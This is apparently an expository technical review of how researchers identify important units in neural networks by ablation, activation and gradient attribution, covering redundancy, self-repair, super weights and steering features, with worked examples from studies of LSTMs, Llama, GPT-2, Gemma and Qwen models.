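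Pochinkov and colleagues removed randomly chosen halves of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, replacing their activity in different ways to measure how much the replacement matters. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when each neuron was set to its most common value, 50% when it was set to its average and 48% when it was set to zero. With activity taken from unrelated inputs, such as random characters or generated text, accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%. Because the neurons were chosen at random, we can't infer from these differences what any of them do. The best replacement also varied between models. In an image model, the most common value, the average and zero were about equally harmful.

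Researchers therefore compare the units they have chosen with a random control, which is an equal number of randomly chosen units removed in the same way. If both removals do the same harm, the chosen units may be nothing special. The comparison is fairer when the random units resemble the chosen ones, because zeroing a very active unit disturbs the network more than zeroing a quiet one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, match their controls in number and type, so that a set of three attention heads and ten MLP blocks has a control of the same make-up. They then calculate:

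necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / intact accuracy

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without the chosen set, the necessity is 0.5. This excludes the 10-point drop that removing any such set would cause.

### A scan of 1,300 units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined every unit in an LSTM language model. An LSTM, a design that was common before transformers, reads text one word at a time. Each unit has a memory, and numbers called gates control how much old content the memory keeps and how much new content it adds. The model had two layers of 650 units each and had learned from Wikipedia to predict the next word.

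The researchers wanted to know how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the model has to retain the information that "boy" is singular while it processes "cars". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Then they set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests.

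Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 reduced performance when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 reduced it when the subject was singular. A dash in the table marks a reduction of less than 10%.

| Sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
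| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Mixed sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Recordings supported this interpretation. Both units stored the subject's number, kept it while the model processed the second noun, and had output weights that separated singular from plural verbs.

Removing any one unit left performance on the simplest sentences unchanged, so the model had to be storing number somewhere else as well. Lakretz and colleagues recorded all the other units and trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from their activity. The classifier succeeded until the second noun appeared, when the activity switched to that noun's number. The researchers identified ten of these short-range units from their activity and output weights. Removing all ten harmed performance on the simple sentences significantly more than removing ten random units, which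 they did 1,000 times.

They also used activity to find units that might control when the model stores and releases a subject's number. They fitted a regression to predict how deeply each word was embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure, and kept the units with unusually large weights. Because correlated units can make such weights misleading, they also removed these units as a group. Performance on sentences with a second noun fell, again compared with 1,000 random sets, although one result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). One of the units, 1150, was active from the subject to the verb and had exceptionally strong connections to the gates of units 776 and 988. The others showed no easily interpretable pattern.

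The scan alone would have identified only two of the mechanism's units. The other units became candidates because of their activity, and removing them in sets provided evidence that the network used them.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the scan on 20 Italian models. They ranked the units by how much removing each one alone hurt performance, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular second noun, removing fewer than four units brought every model's accuracy down to chance. Removing more units pushed accuracy below chance, because the models then predicted a singular verb most of the time. Ranking units by single removals can't reveal units that matter only jointly, so the full mechanism may be larger than these counts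 suggest.

### Parts that every task needs

Removing a part may also have a large effect even when that part isn't specific to the task. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case in Llama-7B. Setting one of the model's billions of weights to zero, in an early MLP, made it write gibberish. As a control, they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than that one.

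| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

A super weight is a single connection rather than a unit, but it acts through an activation that is a unit as this report uses the term. The weight produces an enormous value at one entry of the residual stream, and this value keeps the same size and position through the later layers whatever the prompt. Restoring the value after deleting the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation explains only part of the effect. Without the weight, the model gives far too much probability to very common words. For example, after "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability, but when the weight is removed the top prediction is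 "the", with 9.0%.

A scan that tested Llama-7B only on French grammar would therefore rank this weight first, and a careless researcher might call it a French grammar weight. A scan on arithmetic or history would probably rank it first too. Comparing it with random weights wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it does matter far more than they do.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) showed that these enormous activations vary very little relative to their size, and described them as biases, constants that the network adds regardless of the input. They resemble unit 4 of the four-unit network. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation can help identify them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that if replacing an activation with its average leaves perplexity about the same, the activation is probably constant across inputs.

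A weight's size alone is a poor guide to whether it is a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed that zeroing the super weights listed by Yu and colleagues raised perplexity enormously in five models. In five others, they zeroed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights matter in only some models, but the second test is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activity, so a search by size could have missed them. The spikes were consistent in OLMo-1B, where the same nine weight positions produced the largest ones on all 1,000 text samples.

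Larger components can also be indispensable. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing a very small number of experts greatly reduces the quality of a model's output, especially in mathematical reasoning.

### Needed for this task, or for any task

Removing the units chosen for one task and testing the model on others can expose general-purpose units. Li and Subramani did this with six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They chose a set of units for each task using attribution scores, which estimate the effect of a removal without carrying it out, and then removed the sets. For each task, they compared the harm from removing its own set with the average harm from removing the other tasks' sets.

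When the sets consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the attribution method. These sets had passed the random control on most tasks, but they largely overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six sets shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. The conclusions held under both mean and zero ablation.

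A unit can be called specific to a task only relative to the other tasks tested, whether those are three games or six language tasks. In the simulated microprocessor, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among three games may be essential to a fourth, and Jonas and Kording expected their game-specific results to generalize poorly. They suggested testing a single operation instead. If the chip only repeated the same piece of arithmetic, we would learn more about how it does arithmetic by finding the transistors whose loss stopped it.

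### Removals that help and averages that hide

Sometimes Δ is negative, meaning the network does better without the unit. The short-range units in the LSTM may be an example. After "the boy near the cars", they represent the number of "cars" and so make the wrong verb more likely. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units nearly always had the right number even when the model's answer was wrong. They suspected interference from the short-range units but left this for later work. If they are right, removing the short-range units would improve accuracy on these sentences and reduce it on "the boy greets", so the average Δ over both could be close to zero.

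Small improvements can also be luck. Suppose that removing any one of 1,300 units changes the network's answer on 12 of 600 sentences, and each change is equally likely to fix a mistake or introduce one. No removal really helps, but about four of the 1,300 will appear to produce a net gain of at least 10 correct answers, or 1.7 percentage points. Testing these apparent improvements on new sentences would show that most of them were luck. A researcher who measures the change from the network's original output, as Li and Janson do, can't detect improvements, because that measure counts a corrected mistake as harm.

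Averages can also hide a unit that is essential in one situation. Removing unit 988 made little difference on the mixed sentences, but it reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% when a plural noun followed a singular subject. If the researchers had averaged over the four combinations of singular and plural nouns, and accuracy on the other three had stayed the same, the fall would have been about 8 points instead of 33, and the unit would have missed the 10% threshold in their table.

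Mozer and Smolensky give a smaller example. They trained a network to answer "yes" if inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or if all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit handled the rule and another handled the exception. Their relevance estimates averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit, so the exception unit was the obvious one to trim. Without it, the network would be right in 15 of 16 cases but would always get the exception wrong.

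In language models, the important neurons can differ from one example of a task to the next. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of neurons for each example, then looked for neurons that appeared in at least half of these selections. With one of their attribution methods, these shared neurons made up a median of 3.9% of the selection for a single example. A ranking averaged over the whole task would favour the few shared neurons and could leave out most of the neurons that matter for a particular input.

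## Units that stand in for one another

As units 2 and 3 of the four-unit network showed, removing a unit can change nothing even though the network uses it. The unit may have copies, which do the same job at the same time. It may have a backup, which does little until the unit is removed and then takes over. Or a later layer may routinely cancel part of what the unit writes, so that removing the unit removes the cancellation too. The ablation score is small in all three cases, but the ways of finding the units involved differ.

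### Two rocks and one bottle

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to Lewis's definition of a cause, which ablation relies on. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by Lewis's definition neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to copies. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, although it would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed. This is called preemption, and it corresponds to backups.

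Removing one of two duplicate units can have little effect because a network's outputs level off. Suppose two units each add 5 to a model's preference for "apple" over "pear", and the model turns the total into a probability with the function σ used in linear probes. With both units, the probability of "apple" is 99.995%. Without one of them it is 99.3%, and without both it is 50%. The first removal therefore seems to have almost no effect and the second a large one, regardless of which unit is removed first.

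Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. Components' effects usually add up, so each one's effect can be measured. But Mueller didn't think a method's simplicity justified missing a few units, because some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, and one-at-a-time tests would then consistently miss the units behind those behaviours.

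### Six neurons after "an"

Two years later, Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) reported a case very close to Mueller's in Llama-3.1-8B, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. After comparing several scoring rules, they gave neurons attribution scores on ten million prompts, linked neurons that repeatedly scored highly together, and used the links to divide them into groups. One group contains six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The intact model's first choice after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without these neurons it is "crucial".

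The researchers measured damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p(*w*) ln [ p(*w*) / q(*w*) ]

Here p(*w*) is the intact model's probability that the next token is *w*, and q(*w*) is the same probability after the ablation. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. KL is 0 if the ablation changes none of these probabilities, and it grows as tokens that were likely before the ablation become less likely. If the intact model gave one token a probability of 100%, a KL of 0.06 means that the token still has a probability of about 94%. At 0.7 it has about 50%, and at 4.6 about 1%.

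On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median KL of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. The researchers then zeroed all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, which have 86,016 in total, except for four "always on" neurons that rank highly on prompts of many kinds. The median KL was 0.053. For most of these prompts, the six neurons are necessary as a set. They are also sufficient within their own layers, provided the other layers and all the attention blocks are left intact. Zeroing every MLP neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a KL of 3.15, less than zeroing the six alone, probably because some of the other neurons push the prediction in the wrong direction once the six are gone.

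Shilov and colleagues next tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the group's members on 100 prompts where the group had passed both tests. The table names each neuron by its layer.

| Removed | Left | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 0.06 |
| Any one | The other five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5, 14 | 2, 8, 12, 13 | 0.65 |
| 5, 12, 14 | 2, 8, 13 | 2.20 |
| 2, 8, 12, 13 | 5, 14 | 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 13, 14 | 5, 12 | About 0.2 |
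| 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 | 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | None | 4.56 |

Neuron 14 is the strongest of the six. On its own it lowers KL from 4.56 to 0.68, about as far as neurons 2, 8, 12 and 13 do together, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Removing all six neurons adds 4.5 to the KL, but removing any one of them adds about 0.01 at most, so a selector that removed one neuron at a time would give all six a score near zero.

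In the four-unit network, measuring *z* instead of the answer revealed the redundant pair. KL is already a graded measure, yet it still misses these neurons when they are ablated one at a time. But KL is computed from probabilities, which level off, so the raw scores behind them might show more of each neuron's contribution.

Shilov and colleagues call the arrangement redundant voting. Neuron 14's position supports this reading because the other five neurons are in earlier layers and can't react to its removal. They must already have been doing enough without it, unless later layers made up the difference. The case is less clear for neuron 5, because four later members could change their activity when it is removed. The researchers ran all 64 tests with the other MLP neurons in the six layers removed, except the always-on ones. The tests therefore show how the six share the work among themselves,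 but not how much the removed neurons contribute in the intact model.

Other groups in the same model are much less redundant. One group of seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, copies a name from earlier in the text, such as the filename "Delta.exe". Removing one particular neuron from the group raised mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is in the group's earliest layer, so perhaps the others depend on its output, although the ablations don't test this. A one-at-a-time scan under the same conditions would find this neuron.

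*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) had reported a milder form of the "an" result. It identified four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models and masked every combination of them. Masking one, two or three did mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

### Backups

The best-known backups are attention heads rather than single neurons. They appear in GPT-2-small when it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help write that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the gap between the two names' logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. The gap was 2.57 in the intact model, and removing all three name movers changed it by only 0.28, because eight other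 heads compensated. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

If the backups compensate well enough, simple ablation makes both them and the name movers look unimportant. The figure of 0.28 suggests that Mueller is too hopeful in writing that simple ablation would find the first cause in such a case and miss only the backup.

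McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had found similar behaviour when they removed whole layers from Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared the direct effect, meaning the amount its own output adds to the predicted word's logit, with the drop in that logit when they removed the layer. The drop ought to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In their examples, after the removal, a later attention layer added more to the logit and late MLP blocks subtracted less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss.

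DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which had earlier been proposed as the reason networks have spare components. Dropout switches off random components during training, so networks with spares do better. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, which would have a similar effect, but they call this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of removing single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. They found self-repair in many late heads. It was incomplete on average but varied enormously between tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

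Because repair is incomplete, ablation is still fairly useful for choosing components. Rushing and Nanda argue that importance is so unevenly distributed that an important head will usually stand out even after repair lowers its score considerably. A researcher may still wrongly keep or drop heads near the cutoff. They also found that the backup heads in GPT-2-small sometimes move names in other text without any ablation, so "backup" describes only their role in one task.

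Some mechanisms have no backup that researchers can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections it had identified for the concept of animacy in four models, then repeated its search. It found no compact replacement in any of them, though the search could have missed a more diffuse one.

### Later layers that correct the output

McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to distinguish backups from erasers. A unit contributes *x* to the output, a later component contributes *f*, and the output is *y* = *x* + *f*. If the later component is a perfect backup, *f* is 0 while the unit works and equals the unit's usual value when it doesn't. If the later component is a perfect eraser, *f* is always −*x*. Removing the unit leaves *y* unchanged in both cases, but the behaviour is present only with the backup, because the eraser keeps *y* at 0 whether or not the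 unit is there.

Partial erasure is more realistic than complete erasure. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a component adds *x* and a later one subtracts 0.7*x*. Removing the first lowers the output by only 0.3*x*, because the subtraction disappears too. The low ablation score is then a fair measure of the component's net effect, unlike the low score of a component that has a copy or backup. Rushing and Nanda traced some of this erasure to small sets of MLP neurons that differed between prompts. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

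Some repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before producing its logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components contribute slightly more to the logits. Suppose the right word's logit is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the rest 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The effect also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. For one head, zero ablation enlarged the remaining logits on every token examined, and resampling did so on about 91%.

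Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is mostly correction that was there all along. Deleting a component compares only two states, which can't distinguish a backup switching on from a correction fading away. So they changed the signal in steps while four models judged statements true or false. With λ = 1 the signal has its normal strength, at 0 it is neutral, and at −1 it is reversed. A backup that switched on would stay flat up to some point and then rise. Instead, later components mostly followed a straight line:

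contribution to the verdict = *b* + γλ

Here *b* and γ are constants for each component. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1 with the normal signal to +3.9 at the far end of the tested range, where the signal was well beyond reversal. In the intact model, the neuron opposed the verdict. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2-small's name task also opposed the signal this way, which challenges the best-known example of a backup.

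This is good evidence that some supposed backups are correctors, but it comes mainly from one task, and the researchers had picked components that promote or suppress words about truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more mixed results for GPT-2 XL. After ten heads were removed, the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits, 0.51 of which came from components other than the known suppressors. However, the 0.51 is a net change, so it could include the effects of correctors that nobody has identified.

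Layers also correct each other when no units are removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so the pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

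### Testing sets, and what it costs

The direct remedy is to remove several units at once, but the number of possible sets doubles with every unit added. Shilov and colleagues allowed groups of up to 128 neurons. A group that large has far too many subsets to test them all, so they could test every subset only for small groups that their method had already proposed.

Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The researcher removes the unit whose loss does the most damage, then, with that unit still removed, the one whose loss does the most further damage, and so on. In the "an" group, the first step would give little basis for choosing a unit, because all six have nearly equal scores.

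To find backups, Gong and colleagues start from a set of components that the researcher already knows. They measure every other component's ablation effect twice, with the known set in place and with it removed, and rank the components by how much the effect grows. This takes two evaluations per candidate plus two shared ones. Given the three name movers, the method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, gradient and individual ablation effect, in which case no selector based on those three measures can tell them apart.

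Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead average a unit's contribution over every possible set of companions. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives the formula for a network with *n* neurons:

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [ *V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*) ] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out neuron *i*. *V*(*S*) is the network's performance with only the neurons in *S*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size. Suppose either of two neurons can do a task perfectly on its own. Each adds 1 when the other is absent and 0 when the other is present, so each has a value of ½. Single ablation would give both of them 0.

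An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ subsets, so *HINT* (2022) estimates the values from random samples of them. Sampling reduces the computation but leaves two other problems. Copies share the credit, so each of 100 perfect copies scores only 0.01 and may fall below the cutoff. The formula also gives every set size equal weight, so about half the total weight falls on networks missing more than half their neurons, which may be in states that never occurred in training.

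Keeping only a candidate set of units and removing everything else takes one test per set, but it can miss units that duplicate those in the set. Neurons 5 and 14 preserve the "an" prediction almost as well as all six, so a search for the smallest sufficient set would leave out the other four. Removing only neurons 5 and 14 gives a KL of 0.65, which shows that the set is incomplete. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, state the general rule that a set that preserves a behaviour needs only one unit from each group of copies, while a set whose removal destroys the behaviour needs them all. When units work only in combination, preserving the behaviour requires all of them, and removing any one destroys it.

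*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) proposes removing a direction, a fixed pattern across many units, instead of individual units. In its model, ablating a single unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), because training had spread each feature over many units. Removing the direction removes the feature from all of them at once, but the researcher must already know the direction.

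Mueller, like Chen and colleagues, also recommends the reverse intervention, which is to put a unit's activity into a run that lacks it. Activating one unit at a time exposed the redundant pair in the four-unit network.

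## Choosing units by activating them or by gradients

To activate a unit, a researcher runs the network on an ordinary input, raises the unit's activity partway through, and lets the later layers compute with the new value. The researcher then selects the units whose activation changes the output in the desired way. The researcher can add a constant to the activity, fix it at a chosen value, or multiply it. Multiplying has no effect on a unit whose activity is zero, while the other two methods switch it on, so the choice of method can change which units are selected.

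### Currents in a monkey's visual cortex

The model for this method is an experiment that Salzman, Britten and Newsome published in 1990. Cicmil and Krug describe it in *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015), a review of brain stimulation studies. Rhesus monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and reported the overall direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. The researchers varied the percentage of dots that moved together. They worked in V5/MT, an area of the visual cortex where neighbouring cells tend to prefer the same direction of motion.

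The experimenters first recorded from a site to find its preferred direction and the part of the screen it responded to, and placed the dots there. Then, on a random half of the trials, they passed a 10-microamp current through the electrode. The current made the monkeys more likely to report the site's preferred direction, whether the motion was easy or hard to judge. Raising the current to 80 microamps removed this bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall, probably because the current added noise and spread to other cells. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre also removed the bias.

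Here tuning predicted the effect of activation, but it doesn't always. Some V5/MT cells respond to depth precisely enough to account for a monkey's judgements of small depth differences, but stimulating V5/MT biased judgements of large differences and not small ones. Cells in a neighbouring area respond to the direction the animal is heading, using both vision and the sense of balance. Stimulating them shifted the monkeys' judgements only in the visual task, perhaps because the cells were weakly tuned to balance signals. Cicmil and Krug point out that negative results like these are rarely published, so failures may be more common than the literature suggests.

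An electrode activates every cell near its tip, and an animal can learn to use the artificial signal. After thousands of practice trials, monkeys could detect weak currents in every visual area that researchers had tested. Neither problem arises in a trained network, because a program can change exactly one unit while the weights stay fixed.

### Asking a model who it is

The sweep of 442,368 neurons mentioned earlier applied this method to every MLP neuron in the language model Qwen3-8B. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* (2026) describes pushing each neuron up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". The model normally answers that it is Qwen, a large language model. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), it named someone or something other than an AI. For example, it replied "I am a smallpox virus." when neuron 271 in layer 7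 was pushed up.

Each push changed the residual stream *h* after the neuron's layer:

*h* ← *h* ± α *r* (*w* / ‖*w*‖)

Here *w* is the neuron's output vector, ‖*w*‖ is its length, and *r* is the median length of the residual stream at that layer over the prompt's tokens. The makers started with α = 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the coherent reply with the largest α.

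The push was therefore at least half as long as the residual stream, which contains the output of all the layers so far. A single neuron would rarely write that much on its own. The formula also does not depend on when the neuron is active, so a neuron that never fires on any text could still produce a persona.

Suppose the four-unit network had a fifth unit, with an output weight of 2, whose activity was 0 on every input. Adding 1 to its activity would raise *z* on a B input from −0.8 to 1.2 and change the answer to A. This effect is larger than that of adding 1 to unit 2 or unit 3, although the fifth unit has never contributed to an answer. Multiplying its activity, or removing the unit, would have no effect.

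The sweep has the same limitation. It shows which neurons can make the model claim to be something else, but not which ones the model uses when it answers normally. Finding those would require checking which neurons are active on the unmodified prompt and removing them. Pushing the model along random directions of the same length would show how many odd replies come from the size of the push alone.

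A strong push to a neuron's activity isn't necessarily unrealistic. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in another model have most of their effect when their activity is above the 97th percentile of its usual range or below the 3rd. But the neurons reach these values without intervention, and a researcher could limit pushes to the highest value observed in ordinary text.

The replies also depend on how the prompts are grouped for processing. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when only the grouping changed. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in reruns with three different groupings. All the replies answered the same question, and another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled them without human checks.

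The strength of the push can matter even more. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also constructed two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. Because Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave this way, they don't show how often the output vectors of real neurons do. Still, a researcher who tests one strength can't assume that half that strength would produce a weaker version of the same behaviour.

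### Features that respond and features that produce

Even within a normal range, activating a unit may not produce what it responds to. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often responding to a concept and producing it go together in sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 models. They wanted to improve steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to move its text towards a concept. Researchers usually chose features for steering by looking at the texts that activated each one most.

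The study gives each feature an input score and an output score, both based on a list of 20 tokens. A feature, like a neuron, has a fixed output vector. The logit lens converts this vector into a score for every token, using the matrix that the model uses to produce its logits. The list contains the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

The input score measures whether the feature responds to the tokens on its list. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and found the token in each where its activity peaks:

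input score = (number of these tokens on the list) / (number of these tokens)

The output score measures whether activating the feature makes the model produce tokens on the list. They gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raised the feature's activity by ten times that of the most active feature. With and without this change, they found the listed token that the model ranked highest and calculated:

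*P* = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = *P* with the feature activated − *P* without it

A feature in layer 8 has forms of the word "primary" on its list, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Activating it moderately had no clear effect on the text, and activating it strongly made the model repeat the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has forms of "hair" on its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Activating it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

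A low output score means that a feature doesn't promote the tokens on its own list, but the feature can still affect the output. The "primary" feature, for example, changed how the later layers represented the input and promoted a different word.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer, 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger one. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Only a few features scored highly on both, and even these often behaved like the "primary" feature. For example, one with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

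Choosing features by output score improved steering. The researchers generated 50 short texts for each feature and counted the tokens from its list. The texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random didn't help. But part of the improvement from output scores is guaranteed, because tokens from the same list raise both the output score and the test result.

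AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It grades whether a text contains the requested concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table shows the combined scores for features from two layers of the larger model.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
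| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is roughly the gain over AxBench's figures. Compared with their own run on all the features, the scores rose by a factor of only 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Each feature in the benchmark belongs to one concept, so removing features also removes concepts, and the remaining concepts may be easier. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

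Other work supports the general result. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity correlates most closely with a behaviour weren't the best set for steering. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using both the passages that activate them and the words their output vectors promote. Steering with those neurons worked about as well as methods that need training.

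### From the gradient to the effect of removal

Activating or removing units one at a time requires at least one run of the model for each unit. The persona sweep took 1,891,603 replies, including retries. Attribution scores need much less computation because they use the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when a unit's activity changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes this rate for every unit in a single backward pass through the network.

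If *u* is a unit's activity and *z* is the output, then for a small change δ:

*z*(*u* + δ) ≈ *z*(*u*) + δ · ∂*z*/∂*u*

Zero ablation changes the activity by δ = −*u*. Substituting this and rearranging gives:

*z*(*u*) − *z*(0) ≈ *u* · ∂*z*/∂*u*

The left side is how much *z* falls when the unit is set to zero. The right side is the score known as activation times gradient. If the ablation replaces the activity with some other value *r*, the score becomes (*u* − *r*) · ∂*z*/∂*u*.

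In the four-unit network, *z* = *u*₂ + *u*₃ − 0.8*u*₄, and all four units equal 1 on class A inputs. The scores there are:

| Unit | Activity on A | Gradient of *z* | Activation × gradient | Actual fall in *z* when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The score picks out units 2, 3 and 4, the ones the network uses, and the estimates are exact because *z* is linear in the units. The researcher must rank units by the absolute value of the score, or unit 4 will come last. On class B inputs, units 2 and 3 are at zero, so only unit 4 has a nonzero score. If the researcher measures accuracy instead of *z*, every score is zero, because a slight change in any unit changes none of the answers.

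The LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* tried the version with a replacement value on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the neuron's activity on a different prompt as the replacement. On a prompt that led the model to answer "Austin", one neuron in layer 19 stood out. Giving it the activity it had on a prompt about Sacramento raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15.4%.

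A commenter objected that sorting any neurons by gradient, even random ones, would turn up a few with large effects. The post's author replied that the gradient alone wasn't enough, because many neurons with large gradients hardly changed between the two prompts, and many that changed a lot had tiny gradients. This answers part of the objection, but the score still selects for large effects, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron has an understandable role. The author spent only about 20 hours on the project and calls it exploratory.

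The score predicted the measured effects of changing a few neurons well, but overestimated the effects of changing many at once. Each gradient describes a small change with everything else held fixed, and that condition no longer holds when a hundred neurons change together.

### When the output has levelled off

The approximation can also fail badly for a single unit. In the earlier example of two units that each add 5 to a model's preference for "apple" over "pear", the probability of "apple" is 99.995%. The function σ is almost flat there, and researchers call such an output saturated. Its gradient is 0.000045, so each unit scores 5 × 0.000045 = 0.0002. Zeroing one unit lowers the probability by 0.0066, about 29 times its score. Zeroing both lowers it by 0.5, more than 1,000 times the sum of their scores.

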